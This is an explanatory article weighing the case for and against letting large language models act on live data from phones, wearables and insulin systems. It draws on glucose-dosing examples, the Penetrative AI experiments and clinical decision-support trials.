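# Should large language models act on live data from phones and medical devices?

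## How a language model comes to act on sensor data

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that produces its output one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models. People mostly type questions to them, but companies, hobbyists and researchers have also begun to feed them sensor streams, which are continuous measurements from devices, such as acceleration from a phone, heart rate from a watch, voltage from an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) or glucose from a sensor on the arm. Most of the resulting services explain the data to the wearer, and some suggest what the wearer should do. In a few experimental systems, the model's output changes what a medical device does without requiring anyone's approval.

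Glucose illustrates the difference well because people with diabetes act on their readings many times a day, and an error in either direction can hurt them.

### One reading, from the skin to the model

For example, a person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and has to supply it by injection or pump. This person wears a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), which typically reports a value every five minutes. A filament under the skin produces a tiny electric current that varies with the glucose in the surrounding fluid. Software smooths out some of the noise and converts the current into a concentration. At 22:40 the display shows 130 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). That figure is an estimate, and it is slightly out of date because glucose in the fluid under the skin trails glucose in the blood by some minutes.

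The language model first becomes involved when a program converts the reading into a form the model can take as input. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (Han, Beyan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that cut a signal into short stretches and treat each one as a token, systems that plot the signal and give the model the image, and systems that give the model a written description. For a single glucose reading, text is enough. The program writes "22:40, glucose 130 mg/dL, steady" into the prompt, next to a question or an instruction, and the model processes it like any other text.

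A whole day of CGM data comes to 288 readings, which still fits comfortably as a list of numbers. An ECG is another matter. A standard ten-second recording at 500 samples a second holds 5,000 voltages for each lead (each electrical view of the heart), and there are usually twelve leads. Developers can draw the trace as an image, or have ordinary software compute a text summary such as the heart rate, or train a signal encoder, a separate network that turns the signal into a form the language model can use. (The Penetrative AI experiments, an early attempt to give ChatGPT phone and heart data, used both text summaries and bare numbers.)

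The choice of conversion matters because most conversions discard information. If the program sends the model only "average glucose 142 mg/dL, 3% of readings low", the model cannot infer, however much medical knowledge it has, that all the low readings came at three in the morning.

The model's output is also text. Han and colleagues explain that a language model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next, given the ones before it. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The same procedure produces "Your glucose is steady" and "deliver 0.4 units", and neither sentence can operate a pump by itself. A developer has to write another program that finds the number in the output and sends it to the device. A careful developer also adds fixed safety limits, which are ordinary program rules that block or change a command when it exceeds set bounds. If the model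 can also call software tools, observe the results and choose its next step, developers call it an agent.

How much a language model can affect a person depends largely on the code around it. That code can display the model's output as a message, present it as a suggestion with a button to accept it, or use it to make a pump deliver insulin.

### Informing, recommending and acting alone

Those outcomes correspond to three degrees of action. A system informs when it describes the data and leaves the person to decide what to do. It recommends when it proposes a specific action that a person must approve or carry out. It acts alone when its output takes effect without anyone's approval.

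A worked error shows what changes between them. Suppose the person's target is 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by about 50. Leaving aside food, exercise and insulin already at work in the body, the correcting dose is

dose = (glucose − target) ÷ fall per unit

For the true reading of 130, the dose is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4 units. If the model's output misstates the reading as 180, the dose becomes 70 ÷ 50, or 1.4 units, and the extra unit would lower this person's blood glucose to about 60 mg/dL. Clinicians call a level below 70 hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. It can cause shaking and confusion and, when severe, unconsciousness.

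The more a system does on its own, the fewer chances people have to stop the same model error. If the system only informs, the person sees a message wrongly saying that their glucose is 180 and somewhat high. They come to harm only if they believe it, decide to correct, work out a dose and take it, and at any moment they may glance at the CGM's own display, which still shows 130. If the system recommends taking 1.4 units, the dose is already calculated, the false 180 may not be on the screen, and the person can act on the error with a single tap or injection. If the system acts alone, the pump delivers the 1.4 units, quite possibly while the person is asleep.

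(This assumes that people use the chances they have. How often they do is an empirical matter, and a poor record there would narrow the gap between recommending and acting alone.)

Automatic systems have a defence that a one-off recommendation lacks. A self-running insulin pump works as a closed loop, in which a controller acts on the body, measures the effect and acts again without waiting for a person. After the bad dose, a new reading arrives every five minutes, and once glucose starts to fall, the controller can cut back the insulin. It cannot remove insulin already delivered, which keeps working for hours. The defence also fails if the error repeats. If the model's output makes every reading 50 too high, the controller receives 110 when the true value is 60, which would not trigger it to stop the insulin.

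The diabetes technology blog Diabettech makes a related distinction in *Bolt AI into your loop*, about language models in home-built insulin systems. When a model miscounts the carbohydrate in a photographed meal, the harm is limited because the system caps each dose and partly corrects the mistake over the following hours, and the person is awake and looking at the food. When a model gives bad advice about a setting, such as the "fall per unit" in the sum above, the person may approve it once, and it then affects every later automatic correction, including those made overnight. Halving that setting from 50 to 25 doubles each correction. Both outputs are called recommendations, but bad advice about a setting is considerably more dangerous than that label suggests, because the system keeps acting on it without further approval.

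The stakes of an act matter as well as its degree. Recommending a walk and recommending insulin are acts of the same degree, but hardly anyone would ask for the same safeguards on both.

### What is connected today

The largest consumer services inform users about their data, and most also make recommendations. OpenAI opened its health feature to adults in the United States on 23 July 2026 (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health, which stores the iPhone's health data, including data shared by other apps. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* gives instructions for Oura, WHOOP and Garmin devices. Data from a glucose sensor could also reach ChatGPT through Apple Health if the sensor's app writes to it. ChatGPT answers questions about the data and can send updates without being asked when new records arrive or a new trend appears. It cannot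 write to Apple Health or to a doctor's records, and OpenAI does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

ChatGPT mostly uses connected health data to inform users, but it also makes some recommendations. An illustration in OpenAI's launch announcement shows it proposing a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner because the user had missed a workout. OpenAI has relaxed the permissions somewhat since launch, when ChatGPT asked before using connected health data unless the user had chosen to always allow it. Since September 2026, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions".

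Google's Health Coach, built on Gemini, makes recommendations more openly. It left preview on 19 May 2026 as part of a paid subscription. Google says the coach draws on fitness, sleep, nutrition, location, weather and (in the United States) medical records to suggest what the user should focus on each day. The coach recommends exercise but, for glucose, provides information instead. Thng (2026), in *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*, announced that from April preview users could link a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) and ask how a workout or a slice of pizza had affected their glucose. The announcement included a note that the coach is for general wellness and information only. In September 2026, TechRadar complained of "wild hallucinations" in the Google Health app in *Google Health's mistakes are a grave warning*. Hallucination is the usual word for output stated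 as fact that the model's input does not support.

An announcement by Apple prompted that complaint. On 9 September, Apple (2026) unveiled a redesigned Health app, due later in the year. In it, the company's AI system, Apple Intelligence, summarises heart, sleep and fitness data through the day and offers personal recommendations, such as a better wind-down routine after a run of late nights. Apple's new watches measure heart rate every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day, so some kind of summary is unavoidable. They also give a daily readiness score from 0 to 10 with one of four instructions, from "Recover" to "Go For It". Apple says the score comes from an algorithm developed on data from its own heart and movement study. That algorithm need not involve a language model. Either way, the app and the watch only make recommendations, and the wearer decides whether to follow them.

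Dexcom was the first maker of glucose sensors to use language models in its app. It used Gemini models to write weekly tips on diet, exercise and sleep for users of Stelo, an over-the-counter sensor for adults who do not take insulin (Dexcom, 2024). Dexcom tells Stelo users to take no medical action on their readings without consulting a professional. In July 2025, it extended to Stelo a feature, already available for its G7 sensor, that identifies the ingredients of a meal from a photograph (Dexcom, 2025). Dexcom's *Stelo Adds Enhanced Smart Meal Logging Features* (2026) then announced a nutritional breakdown of each meal. A separate Dexcom product, Smart Basal, uses CGM data to help adults with type 2 diabetes and their clinicians set doses of long-acting insulin. Dexcom announced in November 2025 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, had cleared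 Smart Basal.

Hobbyists have gone further than the companies. For years, some people with type 1 diabetes have built their own closed loops. Doskicz's *How to Create Your Own Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Pump System* lists the parts: a CGM, an insulin pump, a device that connects the pump to a smartphone, and a free open-source app that adjusts the insulin. Loop is one such app, and its developers warn in LoopKit's *Loop for iOS* that it is "highly experimental" and "not approved for therapy". According to *DIY Looping (Open-Source) in Diabetes Care*, guidance from ADCES, an American association of diabetes educators, clinicians do not prescribe these systems but can help patients use them safely. The home-built loops acted on their own long before anyone attached a language model to them. But conventional code chooses the dose, and in the family of systems that Diabettech discusses, users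 can find out why the pump cut their insulin by reading the function responsible.

Language models are now used alongside these loops. A software engineer with type 1 diabetes built GlycemicGPT after going months without a clinician looking at the data. According to jlengelbrecht in *Show HN*, the platform collects readings from a Dexcom sensor and a Tandem insulin pump and has a model write daily briefs, analyse meals and answer questions. These functions only provide information. Other users paste their records into a chatbot. Diabettech sees one benefit in this, because having to retype every number by hand gives the person a moment to reconsider.

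LoopInsights goes well beyond briefs by recommending changes to therapy settings. Its developer, taylorpatterson-T1D, proposed it as an addition to Loop in February 2026 in *LoopInsights AI-powered therapy settings analysis*. The software condenses 3 to 90 days of glucose, insulin and meal data into statistics, sends them to a language model of the user's choice, and returns proposals such as raising the background insulin rate from 0.85 to 0.95 units an hour between three and seven in the morning. The safeguards are well thought out. No proposal may differ from the current setting by more than 20%, and the user must confirm each change and can undo it with a single tap.

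Two details weaken these safeguards. The 20% limit is measured from the current setting, so it limits each change but not the total. Three accepted cuts in a row would take a "fall per unit" of 50 to 40, then 32, then 25.6, and nearly double every correction dose. There is also a hidden developer mode, which the user unlocks by repeated long presses on the screen, that applies the model's changes automatically. With that mode on, LoopInsights can affect a sleeping person's doses without anyone's approval, though indirectly, by changing the settings the pump's doses are based on.

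In research controllers such as DiabAgent, the language model chooses the insulin dose entirely on its own. These systems are experimental, and patients cannot request them as treatment.

People disagree about whether language models should act on live data like this, and on what terms. Supporters argue that the models' wide knowledge can make sense of readings that narrower software cannot interpret, so developers should connect them to the data and improve them through use. Critics reply that a model that invents facts and varies its answers should not decide how to act on the data without a person involved. Others would let a system act only in the specific job for which it has passed tests.

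## The case for connecting language models to sensors

Supporters first point to how much work the usual method takes. To make a phone detect whether its owner is indoors, engineers normally collect many recordings, have people label each one "indoors" or "outdoors", and train a model on them. That model does only one job, so a new question or a new sensor requires new recordings and labels. Supporters think a language model can avoid most of this work because it was trained on the many things people have written about satellites, shopping centres and heartbeats.

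Xu, Han and colleagues (2023) set out this argument in *Penetrative AI* and tested it on phone and heart data. They use the title to mean using a language model's general knowledge to interpret sensor data and operate devices. They conjectured that this knowledge could do work that otherwise takes human experts or specially trained models. They also said that irrelevant answers, wrong accounts of the physical situation, or actions that do not work would count against the idea.

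They also expected practical gains. A developer could instruct the system in plain language, with little programming and few or no labelled examples. The model could follow loose instructions, such as to look for "a significant increase", where ordinary code needs an exact threshold. And because every input reaches the model as text, one model could combine step counts, satellite signals and Wi-Fi names without engineers rebuilding it for each mix.

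### Phone sensors, described in words

For the first experiment, the team used a Samsung Galaxy S8 to make 165 short recordings on campuses, in commercial buildings, in subway stations and outdoors. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had to classify the person as walking or stationary, and as indoors or outdoors. The figures here come from the revised 2024 version of the paper.

The models all received processed sensor data instead of the raw signal. Android's built-in step detector reduced ten seconds of acceleration data, which can contain 6,000 numbers, to a phrase such as "step count: 5/min". Other software supplied the number of satellites the phone had detected, their average signal quality, and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks.

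Every model scored at least 97% at telling walking from standing still, which was easy, as expected, because the input included a step count. Telling indoors from outdoors was harder. GPT-4 scored 88% with a plain prompt, 91% when the prompt added expert hints (for instance, that many satellites with strong signals suggest an outdoor setting), and 94% with the hints and one worked example. On 165 recordings, the rise from 88% to 94% amounts to about ten more correct answers.

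The worked example printed in the paper's appendix contradicts itself. The conclusion of its reasoning, based on 16 satellites, is that the user is outdoors, but the answer below it is "indoors". If the team used the example in that form, GPT-4 improved despite the contradiction, and it is hard to know what the example contributed.

A larger gap is that Xu and colleagues don't report how well a simple rule would score, such as "outdoors if the phone detects more than five satellites". The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could do this job fairly well, but not that the job needed a language model.

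The Wi-Fi names are stronger evidence. In one recording, the phone detected no satellites and 31 networks, including "EastPointCity", "3DG Jewellery" and "WiFi.HK via EPCC". GPT-4 concluded that the user was probably walking through a shopping mall in Hong Kong. A conventional classifier would have needed labelled examples of those or very similar names, and nobody can label every shop's network. The researchers judged that 115 recordings had names informative enough to suggest a place. GPT-4 identified 97% of these, with no false positives, while GPT-3.5 identified 48%. The researchers also measured how closely the wording of each answer matched a reference description of the place, and GPT-4 scored highest of the three models.

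Other researchers took up the idea. *AutoLife* (2024) uses language models to turn a phone's sensor data into a written journal of its owner's life. (Xu and colleagues warn that the same ability could help someone track a person's whereabouts without permission.)

### Heartbeats, from the numbers themselves

In the second experiment, the models received a thinned-out version of the signal itself. The team took ECGs from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a public collection with the heartbeats already marked. They kept 72 readings a second and rounded them to whole numbers, so each five-second window contained 360 numbers. The models had to list the R-peaks, the tall spikes that mark heartbeats, and the researchers compared the resulting heart rate with the true one. The prompt included the instruction "Do not write codes", so the models had to pick the peaks out of the list directly instead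 of writing a small program to find them.

GPT-4's accuracy varied enormously with the prompt:

| Method | Mean error, beats per minute |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, description of R-peaks | 81.84 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step procedure | 92.40 |
| GPT-4, one example with its answer, no procedure | 142.68 |
| GPT-4, procedure and one worked example | 1.56 |
| GPT-4, procedure and two worked examples | 4.80 |
| Five conventional programs, 5-second windows | 3.60 to 9.24 |
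| Five conventional programs, 30-second windows | 0.37 to 1.64 |

When GPT-4 was given only a description of an R-peak, its error was larger than many people's resting heart rate. The description was as good as a textbook's, so knowing what an R-peak is was evidently not enough to find one in a list of numbers. The procedure was to note the overall range, find stretches that start low, jump well above the range and fall back, and then take the largest number in each. Adding the procedure alone did not help, and neither did adding an example with only its answer. GPT-4 became accurate when it had both the procedure and a worked example that followed it.

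According to the project page for *Penetrative AI*, ChatGPT missed most R-peaks without guidance, so the researchers studied how people find them and wrote the steps down. The result is, as they say, a "natural language algorithm". Someone who understood the signal still had to design the method, which complicates the claim that plain language replaces programming. The benefit was that they could write it in English.

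GPT-4's best result beat all five conventional programs on the same five-second windows, but five seconds is an awkward length for measuring a heart rate. The prompt asks for the peaks' heights and not their times, so the rate has to be calculated by multiplying the number of peaks by twelve. Six peaks give 72 beats a minute, and one extra peak gives 84. An average error of 1.56 beats a minute therefore means about one miscounted peak in every eight windows.

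In a 30-second window, miscounting one peak shifts the rate by only 2 beats a minute, which seems to explain most of the conventional programs' improvement. The error of Pan-Tompkins, a standard method from 1985, fell from 5.76 to 1.06. If its rate also comes from counting, both errors amount to about half a miscounted peak per window. A heart monitor records continuously, so a designer would use the longer window, where the best conventional program was off by 0.37. GPT-4 more often failed to answer as the team lengthened the windows from 2.5 to 10 seconds. Ten seconds of this ECG already took about 5,100 tokens.

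The ranking of the prompts is also unstable. In the earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues used half as many readings per second, and GPT-4 did best with two examples (an error of 1.92). In the revised version, two examples gave three times the error of one. A developer could hardly have predicted either result, and choosing a prompt after seeing the scores makes that prompt look better than it would on new recordings.

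The test was probably small as well. Xu and colleagues do not state how many windows they used, but all of GPT-4's errors are multiples of 0.12, which is what 100 windows would produce. If there were 100, GPT-4 miscounted 13 peaks in total when given one example and 40 when given two, while the best conventional program miscounted 30.

The researchers also gave a version of GPT-4 the ECG as a picture. Its error stayed between about 8 and 13 beats a minute whatever the prompt, which is worse than the best result with numerical input but much steadier.

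Xu and colleagues write that GPT-4 "completely avoids hallucinations" on this task, but they count only a failure to produce an answer as a hallucination. A list of peaks that gives a heart rate off by 82 is also a hallucination in the usual sense of the word. Their average errors also leave out the cases with no answer, which makes PaLM 2 in particular look better than it was, because it failed on 95% of windows with the description.

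These models are more than three years old, and today's are far stronger, so the scores are out of date. But the experiments established that a general model could extract a heart rate from bare numbers, under favourable conditions, after seeing one worked example, which few people would have assumed in 2023.

In Communications of the ACM's *Safety Fears Raised Over Risks of ‘Penetrative AI’*, Xu imagines a future doctor questioning an agent about raw medical readings, without heavy signal-processing systems or models trained on data from millions of patients. Xu also expects such systems to reduce downtime and improve safety in factories. Critics in the same article thought the models too unreliable for this, and in the paper's ethics statement, the team calls for further studies before anyone relies on GPT-4 for heart rates. The team's later article, *A New IoT Paradigm in the Era of Large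 Language Models*, nonetheless extends the proposal to networks of devices and to making decisions with them.

Researchers are already studying part of the dialogue Xu described. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had raters compare a language model's explanations of glucose-sensor data with clinicians' explanations, without knowing which was which. The system explains patterns to patients, and its designers did not intend it to make treatment decisions.

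### Information that has no box on the form

The argument from context holds even if the model is not good at reading signals. A conventional insulin controller works from glucose readings, insulin records, carbohydrate estimates and the person's settings. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a controller can use a remark about a changed meal plan, an illness or a faulty device only if a programmer has already provided an input for it and a rule for responding.

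Suppose someone takes insulin for dinner, then cancels dinner and goes for a walk. The controller receives the insulin record and, some time later, falling glucose readings. The person could have explained the situation in one sentence beforehand. A language model can use that sentence along with the readings, and in principle it can cut the background insulin before glucose starts to fall.

Simulation provides some support for this argument. When a simulated patient's infusion site leaked in Li and colleagues' study, giving the model free-text reports raised the control score from 60 to 98 out of 100, though in a single run. The study compared the same model with and without the reports, so ordinary software might also have been able to use the information. A designer could, for example, add a button marked "my infusion site is leaking". The argument is strongest for events that nobody thought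 to make a button for, and for several events happening at once.

Evidence from real patients' records is less encouraging about context, though it helps the claim about training data. Apicella, Arpaia and colleagues (2026), in *It's All in the Way You Say It*, asked general-purpose language models to predict high and low glucose after meals, 30, 60 and 90 minutes ahead. The models had no training for the task. The researchers compared them with conventional models trained on each patient's own data. The conventional models were better at predicting high glucose, but the best language-model set-ups were better at predicting low glucose at all three distances. Low glucose is the more urgent danger, so that is a real point in the supporters' favour. (It is the best of many combinations of model, prompt and data format, which again makes the winner look somewhat better than it is.)

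Apicella and colleagues then gave the models the glucose history as bare numbers, a list of labelled statistics, or a description in sentences. The format strongly affected the results, but none was best throughout. Adding details about insulin, meals and exercise produced no systematic improvement. A model may therefore have the relevant facts in its prompt and still not predict any better, so access to those facts is not enough to support the context argument.

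Language models can also explain their decisions to people in plain language. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, describes a controller that gives a written reason with each insulin dose, where earlier learning systems gave only a number. A patient or doctor could notice from the explanation that the model had misread the glucose trend. However, Sarkar does not treat the explanation as evidence of safety, and fixed safety limits check every dose. The controller also still needed task-specific data, because Sarkar trained it to imitate another program that had already learned to dose insulin.

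### The cost of refusing

Supporters also argue on moral grounds that keeping language models away from patients protects them only if they have something better, and many do not. The World Health Organization's *Health workforce* projects a shortage of 11.1 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, argues that withholding generative AI from those countries' health systems will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment.

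Some make a similar argument for rich countries. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports on an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, whose authors include the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel. They expect AI working alone to be ready for some medical reasoning tasks by 2030, and they think that keeping a person in the process may make care worse. (The American Medical Association disagrees.)

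The access argument has had unusually good tests at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. Most of the staff there are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. A language model comments on their notes, and they decide what to do. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024. The physicians found a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' original notes. The model's advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 visits. It contained something harmful in 115, and in 67 of those the harmful advice reached the final notes. By this count, the tool helped more often than it hurt, but not by a wide margin.

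Results for a later version were better. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial of 9,691 patients in 16 clinics, then measured treatment failures within 14 days. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, clinicians' decisions improved, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. Most of these patients might have recovered either way, and two weeks may be too short to detect a benefit. Still, the trial does not support the claim that refusing the technology leads to deaths.

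All of this evidence concerns written notes. The complaint about sensors is that present devices are poor. Fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care require any action, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, and staff who hear false alarms all day stop responding to them. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes patients who died after staff had turned alarms off or failed to respond. Shortages make this worse. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* describes a children's ward where nurses overwhelmed by false alarms changed the thresholds or silenced the monitors. The same monitors also helped when an alarm showed a child's oxygen falling and a caregiver called a nurse.

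A system that could tell a loose sensor from a child in trouble would be useful on such a ward. None of these alarm studies tested whether a language model can do this, and better conventional software might do it too.

### What would have to be true

The strong form of the case requires a model's general knowledge to work on signals as well as on descriptions of them. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) explains that this is difficult because sensor data are continuous and noisy, with no natural units corresponding to words. The model would have to perform well with a prompt its developers fixed in advance, on people and devices they had not tried. It would also have to add something to what the best conventional program could get from the same recording. A language model used to count heartbeats in 2023 did not meet that last condition once the conventional programs had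 30 seconds to work with.

In a weaker form of the proposal, conventional software counts the heartbeats and the language model only relates the result to the person's medicines, sleep and remarks about the day. Most consumer health services are closer to this. It gives up part of the original idea, since Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which the model is only a language interface to other software's results, but it keeps the Wi-Fi names, which are probably the better half of their evidence.

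The context argument depends on people reporting what happened promptly and correctly, and on the model giving each report the right weight against the readings. If someone writes "just had lunch" but is called away from the table before eating, the system may deliver insulin for food they never ate.

On access, it is fair to compare the system with the care patients would otherwise get, as long as the comparison counts the mistakes the system adds as well as those it prevents. The Kenyan clinics had a trained person between the model and the patient, and some harmful advice still got through. Patients without such a person could gain the most from a good system, but they would also have the least protection against mistakes. Supporters would need evidence from systems that ran without a clinician to justify letting a model act alone there, and the Kenyan studies cannot provide it.

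## The case for requiring a human decision

Critics of the idea begin with the mistakes. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive neuroscience at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that nobody should use present language models without "humans in the loop". Marcus gave two reasons. The models make things up and are unreliable, above all in unexpected circumstances. And a laboratory test under normal conditions does not guarantee that a model will work in the full range of real ones. With the risk of physical harm added, the argument runs as follows:

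1. Language models make errors that nobody can reliably predict.
2. When a model's output controls a device, an error can cause harm that nobody can undo.
3. Good laboratory results do not show how a model will perform in conditions the tests left out.
4. Therefore a person should decide before the output takes effect.

The first premise is about predictability more than frequency. If a glucose sensor always reads 10 mg/dL too high, a designer can correct it by subtracting 10, but no fixed correction works for a model that reports the readings accurately for a month and then makes one up. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, cites hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis. Those rates are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, but Cummings's main point does not depend on them. Cummings argues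 that developers have no reliable method for predicting when a hallucination will occur or how large the error will be.

The second premise holds for only some acts. Nobody can take back a unit of insulin once a pump has delivered it, but a badly timed suggestion to go for a walk does little damage, so the argument is much stronger for pumps than for fitness coaches.

For the third premise, Cummings draws on self-driving cars, which also run on networks trained on data. In March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco drove into the back of an articulated bus. Its sensors had detected the bus, but the software did not correctly identify a vehicle with a flexible middle and in effect filtered out the rear half. Crashes after a car braked for a nonexistent object were about twice as common as crashes after a car missed a real one. The industry learned how common this phantom braking was only from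 cars on real roads.

The conclusion also assumes, though critics rarely say so, that the person will stop enough errors to justify the delay. If people approve nearly everything, the rule adds a step but makes the system very little safer.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, raised a different worry in the same article. Bryson fears that error-prone models interpreting sensor data will produce biased and discriminatory outcomes, and thinks it would "absolutely break justice". Bryson also thinks a system that replaced people would have to be more resilient than they are and at least as innovative, which present models are very unlikely to be. Bryson gave no example, but suppose a model estimates the carbohydrate in European dishes well and in West African dishes badly. Each user sees only their own meals, and each estimate looks plausible by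 itself, so a person approving one dose at a time would not discover the pattern. Requiring a human decision therefore does little about this problem. Someone would have to compare the errors across groups of users.

### Two objections to the phone and heart experiments

Kartik Talamadupula, an officer of the ACM's special interest group on AI, called efforts like the Penetrative AI experiments "misguided at best, and even dangerous". Talamadupula complained of selective reporting, knew of no systematic count of sensible and nonsensical responses, and guessed that the ratio would not be favourable. Talamadupula also objected that the researchers had not discussed how far their test data overlapped with ChatGPT's training data.

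Talamadupula called the selective reporting a "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the questioner. In machine learning, the term usually refers to a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason, so it fits the complaint about training data better than the one about selective reporting.

The charge of selective reporting was too strong even when it was made. The version of the paper that Communications of the ACM quoted already gave average accuracy for each prompt and plotted the distribution of heart-rate errors, so it did not rely on a few chosen replies. It lacked a table of failed responses, which Xu and colleagues added in their revised version. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 gave no valid answer to the indoor-or-outdoor question in 15% of cases, while GPT-4 always gave one. On the heart data, PaLM 2 did about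 as badly as Talamadupula had guessed, but GPT-4 did better.

These failure rates are still not quite the count Talamadupula wanted, because they exclude answers that are valid in form but nonsensical, such as the wildly wrong heart rates GPT-4 gave with the simplest prompt.

Averages have a similar weakness because they can hide large errors. GPT-4's best heart-rate score was equivalent to 13 miscounted peaks in 100 windows. That could mean that 13 windows were each out by one peak, or that 98 were perfect, one was out by six peaks and one by seven. In those last two windows, the heart rate would be wrong by 72 and 84 beats a minute. The average is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a nurse. The distribution plotted in the earlier version showed GPT-4 doing well in most cases, but a safety assessment depends on the few with the largest errors.

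In the revised paper, Xu and colleagues make a good case that the phone recordings were not in the training data, but a weaker one for the ECGs. They collected the phone recordings themselves and kept them confidential, so OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4 on them. The ECGs came from a public database, and the researchers concede that they cannot know whether the companies trained their models on it. They argue that the models are very unlikely to have been trained on the same long sequences of numbers, because the team cut out windows at random, kept only a fifth of the readings and rounded them.

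That makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model could still recall the data inexactly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which training on masked, altered or noisy copies of test examples raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. Cropping and down-sampling are roughly similar alterations, although the experiments did not involve heart signals.

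The results are better evidence against memorisation. If GPT-4 had memorised where the heartbeats were, it should not have needed a written procedure and a worked example to find them. Its huge errors without that help suggest it was working from the numbers in the prompt. This is not conclusive, since a prompt can also help a model retrieve something it has memorised.

### Sensor recordings that GPT-4 had probably seen

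The suspicion about training data proved reasonable for other sensor research. In *Large Language Models Memorize Sensor Datasets! Implications on Human Activity Recognition Research*, Haresamudram and Shanbhogue (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could reproduce five public collections of recordings from wearable sensors. Researchers use such collections to compare methods for recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs.

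The test works like asking someone to finish a line of a poem. The researchers took ten consecutive rows of numbers from a random place in a file and asked GPT-4 for the next row, exactly as it stood in the original. They first showed it seven completed examples from the same file. They made 25 attempts per file and scored each one by the number of single-character edits needed to turn GPT-4's row into the real row:

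similarity = 1 − edits ÷ (length of real row + length of GPT-4's row)

A perfect copy scores 1, but two rows of equal length with no matching characters still score 0.5. The averages ran from 0.74 to 0.94, but the rows themselves are weaker evidence of memorisation than those scores appear to be.

The highest score, for a collection called Capture-24, proves very little because its files contain long runs of identical readings. In one published excerpt, 19 consecutive rows hold the same three values, so GPT-4 could do well by copying the row above. The rotation-sensor readings in another collection, MHEALTH, repeat in the same way. In two other collections, most of the correct output consisted of timestamps, device names and activity labels, which are easy to continue.

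Only the Daphnet collection, which contains movement recordings of people with Parkinson's disease whose walking sometimes freezes, showed clear signs of having been memorised. GPT-4 reproduced many of its sensor values exactly, and Haresamudram and Shanbhogue conclude that OpenAI had likely used the collection in training. They add that a failed test would not rule out memorisation of the other four, because a model may have memorised data that this kind of prompt does not bring out. The evidence is firm for only one dataset, so the title's plural "datasets" goes somewhat beyond it.

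Each row of the Daphnet files ends with a label for what the person was doing, so a model that has memorised the row has also memorised the answer. It could score well on Daphnet without being able to interpret a new patient's movements. The study did not measure how much memorisation had raised any published score, but a high score on an old public dataset can no longer show whether the model interpreted the signal or recalled the answer.

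*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for tables of data in general. It cites research that found these effects where tables had strong verbal cues, such as meaningful column names. On that finding, a table headed "glucose" and "insulin" would be a greater concern than an unlabelled list of voltages. (Daphnet suggests that mostly numerical data are not safe either.)

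Talamadupula also suspected that the models' training data lacked some kinds of sensor data, and that these gaps would cause more hallucinations. A model may have memorized a few well-known recordings and still have seen hardly any data like that from a new watch on an unusual patient. It would then perform best on the tests that are easiest for researchers to run.

Researchers can avoid the problem of memorisation by testing models on recordings that nobody has published, as Xu and colleagues did with their phones. Small changes to the numbers are not enough, according to Haresamudram and Shanbhogue. Memorisation is a strong reason to distrust many existing scores, but a weaker reason to require a human decision permanently, because a model could pass a test on fresh data.

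### What the critics would forbid

"Keep a human in the loop" can mean several rules. One would keep general-purpose models out of insulin dosing. Another would require a person to approve every action. The most severe would suspend generative AI wherever an error could injure someone. The table shows how strict versions of all three would apply to diabetes cases.

| Case | No general-purpose model in dosing | Human approval of every model act | Moratorium |
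|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot explains last week's glucose | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear |
| A chatbot estimates a meal's carbohydrate and the person works out the dose | Permitted if an estimate does not count as dosing | Permitted | Forbidden |
| A general-purpose model proposes a pump setting and the person confirms it | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| A general-purpose model changes a pump setting by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
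| Conventional code adjusts insulin overnight | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

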